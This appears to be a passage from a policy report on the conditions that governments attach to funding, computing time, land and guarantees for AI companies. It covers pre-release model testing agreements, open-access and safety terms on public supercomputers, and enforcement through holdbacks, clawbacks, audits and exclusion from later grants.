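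Suppose a tool costs £40,000 a year and the company gives ten pilot hospitals 25% off. Together they save £100,000 a year. If the company later sells to 200 hospitals worldwide at full price, a 2% royalty would bring in £160,000 a year. The hospitals would lose the discount if the company stopped selling in Britain, as two of the interviewed companies did, but a royalty on worldwide sales would continue. Shares are riskier. Several NHS trusts took shares in Sensyne Health, which analysed their anonymised patient data, and the shares lost almost all their value when the company ran short of money in 2022.

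For most pilots, a fixed discount and a small worldwide royalty above a sales threshold would be enough, and a national template could include both.

### Newer programmes in England and the United States

The AI Diagnostic Fund, which NHS England launched in 2023, gives money to 12 networks of hospitals to introduce AI for chest scans. The networks that will use the tools also choose the supplier. Companies should therefore be less likely than under the award to arrive with products that hospitals are not ready to use, though this also makes the scheme closer to ordinary procurement.

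Evaluators began work on the fund while hospitals were still buying and installing the software. According to *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, the published plan for the second phase, the first phase produced a framework for monitoring the tools, and the second will measure their impact and cost. *Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England*, the plan for an evaluation of AI note-taking, goes further on publication. It promises journal papers, a final report and a public tool for working out whether the technology is worth buying, and anyone can later check whether these appeared.

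In the United States, Medicare, the public insurer mainly for people over 65, started a different kind of programme in January 2026, a six-year pilot in six states called WISeR. Medicare pays technology companies to use AI to check whether certain treatments meet its rules before it pays for them. The companies receive a share of the spending they prevent. This gives them a reason to refuse treatment, so a clinician has to review each refusal, and the companies' payments also depend on quality measures.

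WISeR has stronger legal terms than the English programmes in one respect. Section 1115A of the Social Security Act requires the government to evaluate every pilot of this kind and publish the results in a timely way. The government must also change or end a pilot unless it expects the pilot to improve care without raising spending, or to cut spending without making care worse. An English funder could write both duties into its own terms, but it should not copy WISeR's payment formula, because a company that earns more when patients get less care needs much closer supervision than one that earns a fixed fee.

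### What a randomised trial adds

A Swedish trial shows how much more a funder can learn when a trial assigns participants to the AI at random. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results for about 106,000 women. The researchers randomly assigned each woman to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

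The researchers did not need a historical baseline because the two groups were large and differed only by chance, so any national change in breast cancer care would have affected both equally. Their main measure, registered in advance, was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. This is a harder test than counting the cancers found at screening, since a tool could raise that count by finding slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm.

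| Result | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported screening is no worse on this measure, but not that it is better. False alarms did not increase, and interim results showed that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. A health service can act on these results even without proof that the software prevents interval cancers.

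The Swedish Cancer Society, the country's regional cancer centres and public research funds paid for the trial. The software company did not, so the trial was not co-funded in the sense used here. Researchers chose the measure and the comparison, and the company only had to supply a working product.

The design has drawbacks. Recruitment began in 2021 and the full results came out in January 2026, by which time newer software was on sale. The trial also tested only one product in one part of Sweden, where experienced radiologists read the scans. Britain is paying for a broader test. In February 2025, the government announced £11 million for EDITH, a breast-screening trial planned to include nearly 700,000 women and several AI products. A single hospital or a small company could not run a trial that large, but a national funder can pay for one and make joining it a condition of support for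 any company that wants to sell to the screening service.

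## What do governments ask in return for computing power, land or finance?

Governments that give companies computing time usually ask them to obey the law and report what they did. They rarely ask a company to test a finished model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Some governments have gained early access to the most capable models through voluntary agreements rather than subsidies. Since June 2026, the United States has also used export controls to influence releases.

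### How these deals differ from a trial

A funder can visit a shuttle's route and close it, but when a government provides computing time, the company decides what to make with it. Suppose a start-up uses a public supercomputer to train a model that designs proteins. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the file of numbers it depends on, can run it elsewhere. If someone misuses the model two years later in another country, the supercomputer's operator will have no record of it.

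Conditions on computing time therefore need to apply to the resulting model as well as to the use of the computer. A duty that ends with the start-up's project will not cover most of the period in which the model could do harm. Duties would be more useful if they applied whenever the company releases the model, sells it or gives someone else the weights.

Openness can also conflict with safety, because nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them, whereas a funder can halt a shuttle after a near miss. A funder that wants companies to share their models should require safety testing before release.

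Public land and loan guarantees are even less closely tied to any particular use of AI. A data centre on public land may serve thousands of customers, and a guarantee may support a company's whole business. Neighbours can trace noise or heavy water use to the site, but nobody would trace a fraud committed with a chatbot to it.

Limits on use are also easy to get around. If a government gives a company free computing time for medical research, the company can move its own chips from that research to something else. American chip subsidies had the same weakness. The CHIPS Act barred companies from spending the subsidy on share buybacks, but they could still use their other money. *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, gives the example of BAE Systems, which won $35 million under the Act during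 a multibillion-dollar share buyback programme.

### What the published terms require

Computing programmes usually measure their awards in GPU hours. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the type of chip used to train most AI models, and a GPU hour is one hour's use of one chip.

Britain's main public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, is part of a national network called the AI Research Resource. Isambard-AI's users accept the *Access Terms*, a contract with the University of Bristol, which runs it. Companies and researchers could apply for free computing time through the *AI open access call* (2026), which closed in July.

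The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a European partnership, buys and runs supercomputers. It offered companies time on them through a call for AI projects (EuroHPC JU, 2024) before it opened its current AI Factories scheme for companies. It is now choosing consortia to build much larger sites, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

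| | Isambard-AI standard terms | UK open access call, 2026 | EuroHPC AI call, 2024 | EU AI Gigafactories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the public provides | Time on the supercomputer | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours | A free allocation for one year | Payment for a share of the computing time |
| Who qualifies | Holders of public research grants, unless the university agrees otherwise | UK researchers and companies | Companies, public bodies and researchers in eligible countries | Consortia that build in the EU |
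| Publication | Users share "useful results" with the public | Depends on the offer letter | Final report, which EuroHPC may publish after a year | None in the call's summary |
| Safety testing | No specific test, but users follow AI law and government guidance | No specific test, but applicants explain how they will manage ethical issues | None listed | None in the call's summary |
| Security | Export controls and approved data locations | Research-security questions, plus Isambard-AI's terms | No military use of results | Limits on foreign participants and high-risk suppliers |
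| Sharing models or data | Results freely available, but no specific duty to release weights | Depends on the offer letter | None listed | The EU and member states receive computing time |
| Penalties | Suspension, termination or legal action | The same, under Isambard-AI's terms | Possible bar on future applications | Probably penalty clauses or termination |

The Bristol contract comes closest to a general safety condition. Users must run AI "in accordance with any governmental guidance, regulations and/or law", which could turn voluntary guidance into a binding duty. But the contract doesn't name the guidance. It refers users to the Office for AI, which the government has since absorbed into a larger department, so a start-up would struggle to tell which documents apply.

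The open access call addresses safety only at the application stage, where one of its four criteria covers ethics and responsible research. Other applicants assess the proposals, each reviewing up to five. They may be good judges of whether an idea is new, but they don't have to know anything about how someone could misuse a protein model.

Start-ups can also apply for computing time through Sovereign AI, a government unit that backs British AI companies. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists four criteria: strategic relevance, plans for growth, technical quality and need for computing power. Safety is not among them, although the unit carries out due diligence and expects companies to obey the law.

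The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) found that governments most often required open publication and particular licences, and that few asked for shares or profits. In the United States, researchers competed on merit for access to the National AI Research Resource pilot. India subsidised chips and tried to prevent resale. A ban on resale is a sensible first condition for any discount, because if the state pays 40% of the price, a company could resell its computing time at 80% of the market rate and keep the difference.

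### Could these awards train a dangerous model?

Safety conditions would achieve little if the awards were too small to train anything dangerous. The largest award under the British call is 1.4 million GPU hours. Each of Isambard-AI's chips can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. The total would be:

1.4 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

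The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires the developer to evaluate it for serious dangers. The largest British award would provide enough computing power for about a fifth of that number of operations.

However, a 2023 American executive order set a much lower reporting threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold shows what officials thought worth watching. The largest British award provides about twenty times that many operations, and engineering biology is one of the call's priority areas.

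A Korean project shows roughly what this much computing can produce. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes A.X K1, a language model that SK Telecom built with government support. The company trained it on 1,024 to 1,536 advanced chips for about 73 days, or roughly 1.8 to 2.7 million GPU hours. It then released the weights for anyone to use, including commercially, though the government may not have required it to.

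A project's computing time can also understate its risk. According to CNAS, most countries with model projects adapt an existing open-weight model. Adapting a model takes a small fraction of the computing used to build it. A funder should therefore ask which model the applicant will start from and what the adapted model might be able to do.

A fixed review cost, like the reporting costs discussed earlier, is a greater burden on small awards. Suppose a GPU hour costs £2 and an outside safety review costs £20,000. The *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* call from UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, offers small companies 20,000 GPU hours. The review would cost half the value of that award, but less than 1% of the value of the largest open access award. A short questionnaire would be enough for most small projects, while large projects and those on risky subjects, such as finding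 flaws in software, would need a full review.

### Research terms for commercial users

The rules for companies using Isambard-AI appear to contradict each other. The University of Bristol's contract forbids "any commercial use". The university's *Schedule 1*, an extract from the government grant for the machine, also forbids research for "private or commercial consumption or gain". Yet UKRI offers time on the same machine to help companies develop products before launch.

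The government may resolve this in its offer letters. The university can agree in writing to accept projects without a public research grant, but that exception does not explicitly lift the ban on commercial use. If everyone ignores one clause, users have less reason to take the others seriously. UKRI should publish its standard offer letter and say which document takes precedence.

It is also unclear what a company must share. Users have to make "useful results" available, but they own the intellectual property they create. A company could publish a paper about its method, keep the model secret and argue that it had complied. If the government wants weights, safety test results or a summary of the training data, the contract should list them.

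The reporting duty in the grant extract is narrow. UKRI can request information about outputs and outcomes for seven years after the grant ends, but the extract defines the funded project as buying, running and managing access to the supercomputer. It expressly excludes the users' own research, so the university does not have to report on the models that people trained with the machine.

Users have a weaker duty to cooperate when UKRI, the government or a court requires information, or when the university wants to check compliance. The university could fix this by requiring users to report for seven years on each model they trained there and released. The report could be one page a year and cover who can obtain the model, any serious misuse and any important changes.

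### Penalties that weaken as the project ends

While a project is running, the operator of a supercomputer has powers that most grant funders lack. Bristol can halt a program immediately to protect the system or its other users, suspend an account if the user seems to be breaking the terms, and end access after a serious breach.

These powers are much weaker once the company has trained its model. The company can't return GPU hours it has used, and the small-company awards last only three months. By the time anyone finds a problem, the company may no longer need the machine. The operator could keep more leverage by releasing a large allocation in instalments, each after a short progress report.

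Enforcing these conditions also depends on someone noticing a breach. In April 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked what monitoring and audits would stop people using government-provided computing power to infringe copyright. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer for the government, Baroness Lloyd (2026) said that a suspected breach could lead to an investigation, suspension, withdrawal of computing time or contractual remedies. She described no routine audit and gave no example of a penalty. An author whose books are in a private training set will seldom have the evidence to raise a suspicion.

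The government has less direct control if it pays for commercial computing instead. Sovereign AI's *Investment beyond the cash* (2026) promised £250 million in credits for commercial cloud services. The cloud company runs the machines and holds the logs, so the government would need that company to agree to preserve the logs and to suspend a customer on request.

### From free computing to shared computing in Europe

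EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* requires users with general access to its supercomputers to make their results openly available. Companies in the AI Factories scheme usually face lighter terms. EuroHPC JU asks them to acknowledge the support, contribute to events that publicise results, and file a report after their allocation ends.

Public computing power attracts companies partly because they can get it quickly. Under EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), a small company can get computing time within two working days after checks on eligibility and technical feasibility. A start-up can then find out cheaply whether its idea works. Two days is too short for a serious safety review, but one could take place later, before the company releases anything.

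To encourage reporting, the 2024 call allowed EuroHPC to disqualify later applications from anyone in a research group whose project failed to file its final report within three months. That penalty should matter to a company that expects to apply again, but not to one that has raised enough money to buy its own chips. The call also barred military use of the results, but did not set out how anyone would check this after the final report. Britain's Sovereign AI, by contrast, lists "dual-use systems" among its priorities.

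Gigafactories involve a different bargain. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) announced up to seven sites, for which the public sector will act as an anchor customer, committing to buy computing time early so that private investors take less risk. The EU expects this to attract more than €20 billion of private money.

Under EuroHPC JU guidance issued before the call opened, the EU and member states were to receive a share of each site's computing capacity for five years, which they could pass on to start-ups, researchers and public bodies. The public would therefore get computing capacity even if the consortium's own AI products failed.

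The payment schedule is also better for the funder than an ordinary grant's. Slides on gov.pl, the Polish government's website, show public money arriving only after officials accept the first working installation. The funder would therefore keep its leverage during construction, for which consortia would have up to 18 months. But a consortium must find the money first, which favours large companies. The slides are not legally binding, and the final contracts could differ.

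The clearest published requirements cover who controls the sites and how the sites use resources. Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026) describes a majority-ownership rule for consortia and a ban on "high-risk vendors". Applicants to the call are also expected to follow good practice in energy and water efficiency. The call's summary doesn't mention testing the models that customers train.

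A gigafactory's operator may rent computing time to hundreds of developers, so any safety duty would have to pass from the operator to its customers. The easiest place to start is the public share of computing time. The EU could require anyone who uses it to train a large model to complete a safety evaluation before release. The deadline for the larger sites passed on 3 December 2026, but bids for the medium-sized ones remain open until February 2027, and the hosting agreements come after selection.

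### What a memorandum commits a company to

A memorandum of understanding records what two sides intend to do, usually without creating legal duties. Britain signed one with OpenAI in July 2025, and the technology department published it as *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*. It is voluntary and covers three main subjects.

| Subject | What the two sides intend | What a binding agreement would specify |
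|---|---|---|
| Public services | Find uses for advanced AI in government and business | The service, the price and who may use the data |
| Infrastructure | Explore investment in British computing capacity | The amount, the site and a completion date |
| Safety | Share technical information with the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body | Which models, how long before release, and what happens if the company refuses |

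A few meetings would satisfy a verb such as "explore", and OpenAI would break no promise if it decided against building a data centre. The safety part of the memorandum is the most useful for the public, but it gives the institute no right to a particular model by a particular date. The memorandum therefore fails the written test from the first section, which counts only binding obligations.

A memorandum can still be useful. Engineers on both sides learn whom to call, and a company may share more when its lawyers don't have to negotiate every document as a contractual duty. A memorandum can also come before a binding agreement. But a signed memorandum is not enough reason to give a company land, computing time or a large public contract. Officials should first turn the intentions that matter into contract terms.

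### What happened with the railroads

Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) compares AI data centres with the American railroads of the 1860s. Under a law of 1862, railroad companies received thirty-year government loans at low interest and alternating one-mile sections of public land along their tracks. The government had valued the land at its price before the trains arrived, so the companies profited when the trains made it more valuable.

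In return for the subsidy, Congress required the railroads to carry government freight and passengers cheaply, but this protected only the government. Farmers in towns with a single line paid whatever the railroad charged, and a short haul to Chicago could cost twice as much per unit of weight as a longer one on a route with competing lines. In 1887, 25 years after the subsidy, Congress created a regulator to prohibit unfair preferences.

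Brookings concludes that subsidised AI infrastructure should be open to everyone on fair terms. The gigafactory plan partly meets this recommendation. The public's share of computing time can go to users other than the owners, but the owners would decide who gets the rest.

The danger of monopoly is smaller in computing than it was with railroads, because a start-up can rent chips from several cloud companies, while a farmer could not choose another railroad. Two companies can't use the same chip at full capacity at the same time, so Brookings's description of computing capacity as something people can share without using it up fits data and software but not chips. An open-access rule therefore has to set who goes first when a machine is full. Britain ranks the applications to its open call and uses a partly random draw to choose among the strong ones. The government can also pause a project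 for an urgent national need.

A funder needs to set conditions on safety as well as fair access. Fair access protects competitors and customers, but a railroad that charges everyone the same price can still carry explosives through a town. Safety conditions are needed to protect people who may never use the service.

### Proposals for stronger terms

Davies and Vipra (2025) interviewed more than twenty policymakers and experts for *Computing Commons*, an Ada Lovelace Institute report. Davies and Vipra worry about "value capture", in which public spending on computing mainly benefits private companies. They suggest requiring users to publish their findings and share the models they train, while letting others build commercial products from them. Safety testing could be another condition, with regulators and standards bodies helping to design it.

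The proposal suits a university well, but a start-up would lose much more under it. If the model is its only valuable asset, releasing the weights gives its work to larger competitors. A company could instead publish its test results and a description of the model, and give researchers controlled access. It could release the weights later, once they have less commercial value and somebody has tested them. Davies and Vipra also warn that overly restrictive terms could deter valuable research.

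The AI Now Institute proposes tougher terms for all federal support to AI companies and data centres. The government would automatically recover payments from a company that broke its promises. Officials would check job claims against wage records and energy claims against audited utility bills, rather than let companies certify their own compliance. Companies would also have to report water and energy use every month, limit executives' pay to $5 million, forgo share buybacks, and pay the full cost of the power infrastructure their data centres need.

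Independent checking would be the easiest part for public computing programmes to copy. A supercomputer already records how many hours each project used, so its operator can compare these records with the company's report. AI Now's ownership rules are useful too. They would apply limits to a parent company and all its subsidiaries together, so a large firm couldn't collect several small-company awards through separate legal entities.

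Pay limits and buyback bans have little to do with the harm a particular subsidy might cause, though they may be good policy. Each unrelated term a funder adds leaves it with less bargaining power to secure safety conditions. AI Now would accept fewer data centres as a result of such terms, because it prefers to repeal the subsidies altogether. A government that wants the data centre built has to choose its conditions more carefully.

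The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes that any data centre on federal land be publicly owned, serve public research and run entirely on renewable energy, excluding nuclear power. That may be the right use of public land, but the conditions would not influence private data centres, because a private developer could not meet the ownership rule and would build on private land instead.

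### Can companies simply refuse?

Small companies have reason to accept demanding terms. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications in three months, together seeking more than 67 million GPU hours. That is about 1.4 times the 48 million or so that Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips could provide in a year of running non-stop. Applicants may ask for more than they need when the time is free, but demand is high enough that the government can choose companies that accept safety conditions.

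Computing time gives a funder little leverage over firms with their own data centres, because they can decline it (see the first section). A safety condition on public computing would therefore miss the companies most likely to build the most capable models, while burdening their smaller competitors. That burden is justified where a small company's model is itself dangerous, as a specialised biology model might be.

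Large companies may still want other things from governments. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that a government guarantee could help pay for computing infrastructure, then softened the remark after criticism. Brookings cites a McKinsey estimate that worldwide spending on AI data centres will reach $5.2 trillion by 2030. At that scale, even a small reduction in borrowing costs is valuable.

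Suppose a government guarantees a company's $10 billion loan, which lowers the interest rate from 8% to 6% and saves the company $200 million a year. Under the acceptance model described earlier, the funder could ask for a great deal, because the company could pay for extensive safety testing and still gain. But if the company has a 5% chance of defaulting, and lenders would then lose 60% of the money, the public takes on an expected loss of $300 million. A guarantee may look free in the year a government signs it, so officials may ask for too little.

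In January 2025, President Biden ordered US agencies to offer federal sites for AI data centres. Developers would have had to meet security standards and cooperate with government evaluations of models for national-security risks. President Trump revoked the order that July, before any data centre had opened under it, so we did not learn from it whether leading companies would accept model testing in exchange for land.

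### Access to frontier models has come from other powers

The first government tests of leading AI models before release relied on voluntary agreements. In August 2024, the US government's AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

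Neither agreement offered a subsidy. The companies gained testing by experts, including some who knew about national-security threats, and could show customers and politicians that they took safety seriously. Government access under such agreements depends on the companies' continued goodwill. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading laboratories had not yet given Britain's institute early access, despite commitments made at a summit the previous November.

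American policy became more forceful in June 2026. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not require a licence. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, and normally apply to goods such as advanced chips. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

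OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After what happened to Anthropic, a company has good reason to join a framework even if the order calls it voluntary. The Commerce Department could apply this pressure without having funded anyone, and a company could lose far more in sales than a free allocation on a public supercomputer is worth.

A government can force a company to withdraw a model without testing it well. A useful testing requirement would specify which models it covers, what the testers look for, and how a company can challenge the result. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still refusing to release information on its AI testing framework in early November. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials found dangerous abilities, whether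 a company fixed them, or whether officials treated competitors alike.

Few other governments could use export controls in this way, because most of the leading developers are American. Many also depend on American suppliers for their public computing. CNAS found chips from one American company, NVIDIA, in 45% of the state-backed infrastructure projects it tracks. Users of Isambard-AI, a publicly funded British computer, must follow American as well as British export rules. A smaller country that wants to test leading models before release will probably need a law covering everyone who sells them there, or testers good enough that companies want their help.

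## How can funders enforce conditions, and what gets in the way?

Few funders have a tool as forceful as an export control. Their power comes mainly from money they have not yet paid, money they could demand back, and grants the company hopes to win later. They can also inspect the company's records and tell the public when it breaks a promise. Withholding a payment until the company delivers the data is easier than recovering money already paid, which requires officials to notice the breach and prove it.

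### Money the funder has not yet paid

Milestone payments suit results that are easy to check. Britain promised the battery start-up Britishvolt about £100 million towards building a factory, payable as construction advanced. The company fell behind, the government refused to release money early, and Britishvolt collapsed in January 2023 without receiving any of it.

Funders should tie milestone payments in an AI trial to the delivery of evidence rather than to good results. A company that earns £200,000 for driving 5,000 miles with fewer than ten takeovers has a reason to leave the tenth out of its records. Paying the same sum for a complete record of the 5,000 miles removes that reason.

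A holdback is a share of a grant that the funder pays only after accepting the promised data and reports. Under terms published in February, Innovate UK (2025) withholds 10% of the maximum grant until it has the final claim with supporting evidence, a project report, a completion form and an independent accountant's report. A company that files more than 90 days after the project ends loses the 10%.

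That list does not include trial data. A shuttle company could file its paperwork, collect the 10% and withhold its takeover records, unless its offer letter required them. Innovate UK updated its standard terms on 17 November 2025, so newer grants may differ.

Innovate UK pays the rest of the grant quarterly, after the company has spent the money. A monitoring officer reviews each project and cannot approve a claim without satisfactory evidence of technical progress, spending and management. A funder could also require the quarter's trial records, so that it would discover a missing data field after three months instead of at the end of the trial.

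### Money already paid, and grants still to come

A clawback is a funder's right to recover money already paid if the recipient breaks the conditions. Innovate UK can reclaim some or all of a grant after giving the company 30 days to respond. Connected Places Catapult's *Grant Terms & Conditions*, which cover transport innovation grants funded by the Department for Transport, give a recipient 30 days to fix an ordinary breach. The Catapult can also deduct what a company owes it from other payments due to that company, which is much easier than suing.

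A company has little reason to fear that a funder will reclaim a whole £3 million grant over one missing month of logs, because doing so would look absurd. Deductions scaled to the breach are a more believable threat. For example, the company might repay 2% of the grant for each monthly file it fails to deliver.

Clawbacks also work better when a number triggers them. EU rules, which Norway also follows and its Research Council reproduces, require a clawback mechanism for research facilities that receive public money for both commercial and non-commercial work. If a public supercomputer does more commercial work than the funder assumed, its subsidy may exceed the legal limit, and the operator must return any excess. A draft revision would end this duty after ten years, according to Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER*.

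Schmitz reports that European firms have begun designing projects to stay just below €50 million, the threshold at which clawback rules would apply. A funder of AI trials could avoid this by applying the same percentage to grants of every size.

Excluding a company from later funding costs the funder almost nothing. Innovate UK's *Commercialising Connected and Automated Mobility* (2022) barred companies from winning a grant if they had an overdue accountant's report or had broken the terms of an earlier grant. Innovate UK's standard terms also let it consider individuals' conduct, so the people behind a breach can't escape their record by starting a new company.

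Excluding companies from future funding deters those that depend on grants much more than rich ones that apply once. It also requires funders to share records, because otherwise a city won't know that a company withheld data from a national agency. US federal agencies can bar a recipient from awards across the federal government, normally for no more than three years.

### Audits and public naming

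Innovate UK can appoint an auditor, and the company must give the auditor access to the project's records within two weeks. Innovate UK pays for the audit, but may charge the company for it if the auditor finds that the company misused the grant. When investigating a grant, Innovate UK's parent body can also visit the company's registered office without notice. These are strong powers, but the routine checks are financial, so an accountant may confirm that the company paid its engineers without checking whether it reported every near miss.

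A technical audit can detect missing data by checking a small sample. Suppose a shuttle company leaves 5% of its journeys out of the file it delivers. An auditor picks 60 journeys at random from the passenger bookings and looks for each one in the file. The chance of finding at least one missing journey is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The list of journeys has to come from a source that the company did not prepare for the audit, because otherwise the company could leave the same journeys out of both the list and the file.

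Publicly naming companies that miss deadlines costs even less, and it should worry a company that wants to sell to other cities. The Bennett Institute's list of overdue clinical trials, described earlier, shows how simple this can be. A funder could publish a table of every report and dataset that each company owes, marked as due, accepted, late or waived.

Standard British terms make it needlessly hard for funders to name companies that deliver late. Innovate UK treats everything a company discloses to it as confidential and commercially sensitive unless the two sides agree otherwise. The Catapult's recipients may not publish anything that refers to the project without the Catapult's written agreement. A funder that wants to name late companies should state in the grant agreement that delivery dates and waivers are public.

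### How large does a holdback need to be?

Suppose a company has a £3 million grant and values keeping its trial data secret at £1 million. If it withholds the data, it loses the holdback and risks losing the rest of the grant as well. For a grant *G*, a holdback share *h* and a probability *p* of losing the rest, the expected cost of withholding the data is

*G* × [*h* + *p*(1 − *h*)]

With a 15% holdback and a 10% chance of losing the rest, withholding the data loses the company £450,000 for certain and another £255,000 on average. The total of £705,000 is less than secrecy is worth to the company, so it withholds the data. A 30% holdback raises the total to £1.11 million, which is more than secrecy is worth, so the company complies.

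| Terms | Expected loss of holdback | Expected loss of the rest | Total | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% holdback | £300,000 | £270,000 | £570,000 | Withholds |
| 15% holdback | £450,000 | £255,000 | £705,000 | Withholds |
| 30% holdback | £900,000 | £210,000 | £1.11 million | Delivers |
| 30%, but the company has only £500,000 that the funder could recover | £900,000 | £50,000 | £950,000 | Withholds |
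| 30%, but there is a one-in-five chance that the funder pays the holdback anyway | £720,000 | £210,000 | £930,000 | Withholds |

The break-even holdback is about 26%. The funder could instead keep the holdback at 15% and raise the chance of a clawback to about 22%, but that would require investigators and lawyers, while raising the holdback only requires changing a number in the agreement.

The last two rows show how easily the 30% holdback can fail. A company with few assets has little to fear from a clawback, and a funder known to pay in the end loses much of its deterrent. Even the 30% holdback is too small if preparing the data costs £150,000, because withholding the data is then worth £1.15 million to the company. Paying for data preparation separately would solve this.

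The threat of exclusion from later grants could persuade some companies to comply. With the 15% holdback, the company would still be £295,000 better off breaching the conditions. It will comply if it expects later grants to be worth more than that to it and believes that a breach would rule it out.

### What a holdback costs a small firm

A large holdback hurts small firms even when they meet every condition. Suppose the £3 million grant comes in eight equal quarterly payments, and the funder keeps 30% of each until three months after the trial ends. The firm waits two years for the first £112,500 and three months for the last. If it borrows at 12% a year to cover the withheld money, it pays about £120,000 in interest, or 4% of the grant. A 10% holdback would cost it about £40,000.

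A firm that can't borrow has to find up to £900,000 elsewhere or turn down the grant. Firms already wait months for ordinary grant payments. Under Innovate UK's terms, a company that pays a bill on the first day of a quarter may wait about five months to be reimbursed, because the quarter lasts three months, the company then has up to 30 days to claim, and payment normally takes up to another 30 days.

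The funder could release each quarter's holdback as soon as it accepts that quarter's data. This would cut the interest to £27,000 but put only £112,500 at stake at a time. If most of the £1 million secret lies in the records of one bad crash, the company would rather lose £112,500 than hand them over. The funder would do better to keep the full holdback and pay the interest when it releases the money, which would cost it about £120,000 and leave the whole £900,000 at stake.

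### Paying for openness

Funders can also reward companies for sharing. EU law generally restricts subsidies to companies, but the General Block Exemption Regulation lets governments pay certain kinds without the European Commission's prior approval. Article 25 of the regulation, as reproduced by the Research Council of Norway, limits the share of a research project's costs that a government may cover. The limit rises by 15 percentage points, up to a maximum of 80%, if the company shares the results widely through conferences, publications, open repositories or open-source software.

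| Company size | Experimental development | With the bonus | Industrial research | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 25% | 40% | 50% | 65% |
| Medium | 35% | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Small | 45% | 60% | 70% | 80% |

Suppose a large company runs an €8 million trial that counts as experimental development. The bonus raises the most a government may pay from €2 million to €3.2 million. If the company values its secrets at €1 million, the extra €1.2 million is enough to persuade it. A small firm doing industrial research gains only ten percentage points, because it reaches the 80% limit.

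The bonus is a weak incentive to publish under the current rule, because dissemination is only one of several ways to qualify for the same 15 points. A project also qualifies if a company works with a university that bears at least 10% of the costs and may publish its own results, or if a large firm collaborates with a smaller one and neither bears more than 70% of the costs. Many trials already have such partners, so their companies would gain nothing more by publishing. The wording is also loose enough that a few conference talks might count, even if the company shared no incident records.

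A government can fix both problems in its call for bids, because the percentages are only upper limits. It could offer every applicant the ordinary rate, reserve the extra 15 percentage points for openness, and define openness as delivery of a listed dataset. It should pay the bonus last, after accepting the data. The bonus then works like a holdback without delaying the ordinary grant.

Under Article 25, a company can also get the 15 points if it commits to license its protected results to any interested party in the European Economic Area at a market price and on equal terms. This might suit a company that has built a valuable set of labelled crash scenes and would share it only for a fee.

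If funders pay companies a bonus for openness, the public might pay for information that a credible threat would have obtained for free. The companies with the worst safety records are also the most likely to decline the bonus, because they have the most to hide, and their absence would bias any pooled results. A bonus therefore suits extra material, such as labelled video or code, better than basic counts of crashes and miles.

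The current regulation expires at the end of December 2026. The European Commission's *Review of the General Block Exemption Regulation* gives 1 January 2027 as the planned start date for the replacement. The draft that Lexxion analysed adds a category of "applied research", so governments would not have to separate industrial research from experimental development. Funders should check the final percentages before announcing a rate for 2027. Britain is freer to design its own bonus, since EU state aid rules now apply there only in limited cases. The 2022 self-driving competition used the same ordinary rates as the EU but offered no bonus for publishing results.

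### How often do governments use these powers?

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gives US federal agencies an unusually strong power over inventions they have funded. A university or company can own an invention it made with federal money. But if the owner fails to bring the invention into use, or does not meet health or safety needs, the funding agency can "march in" and require the owner to license it to others.

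In the following four decades, no agency did so. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned down at least six petitions, most of them about drug prices. It rejected the last of these, over the prostate cancer drug Xtandi, in 2023. Later that year the Biden administration proposed letting agencies consider a product's price, but it left office without finalising the change.

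Part of the explanation is procedural. A march-in order issued on some grounds, including failure to bring an invention into use, cannot take effect until the owner has exhausted its appeals, which could take years. Supporters of the power argue that the threat alone makes owners behave better. They may be right, but owners will take the threat less seriously if nobody ever carries it out.

In August 2025, the Commerce Department announced it was starting the march-in process over Harvard's federally funded patents, during a wider dispute between the university and the Trump administration. Recipients can reasonably fear that a government will use a dormant power for reasons unrelated to the grant. A funder can reduce that fear by listing exactly which breaches trigger each penalty.

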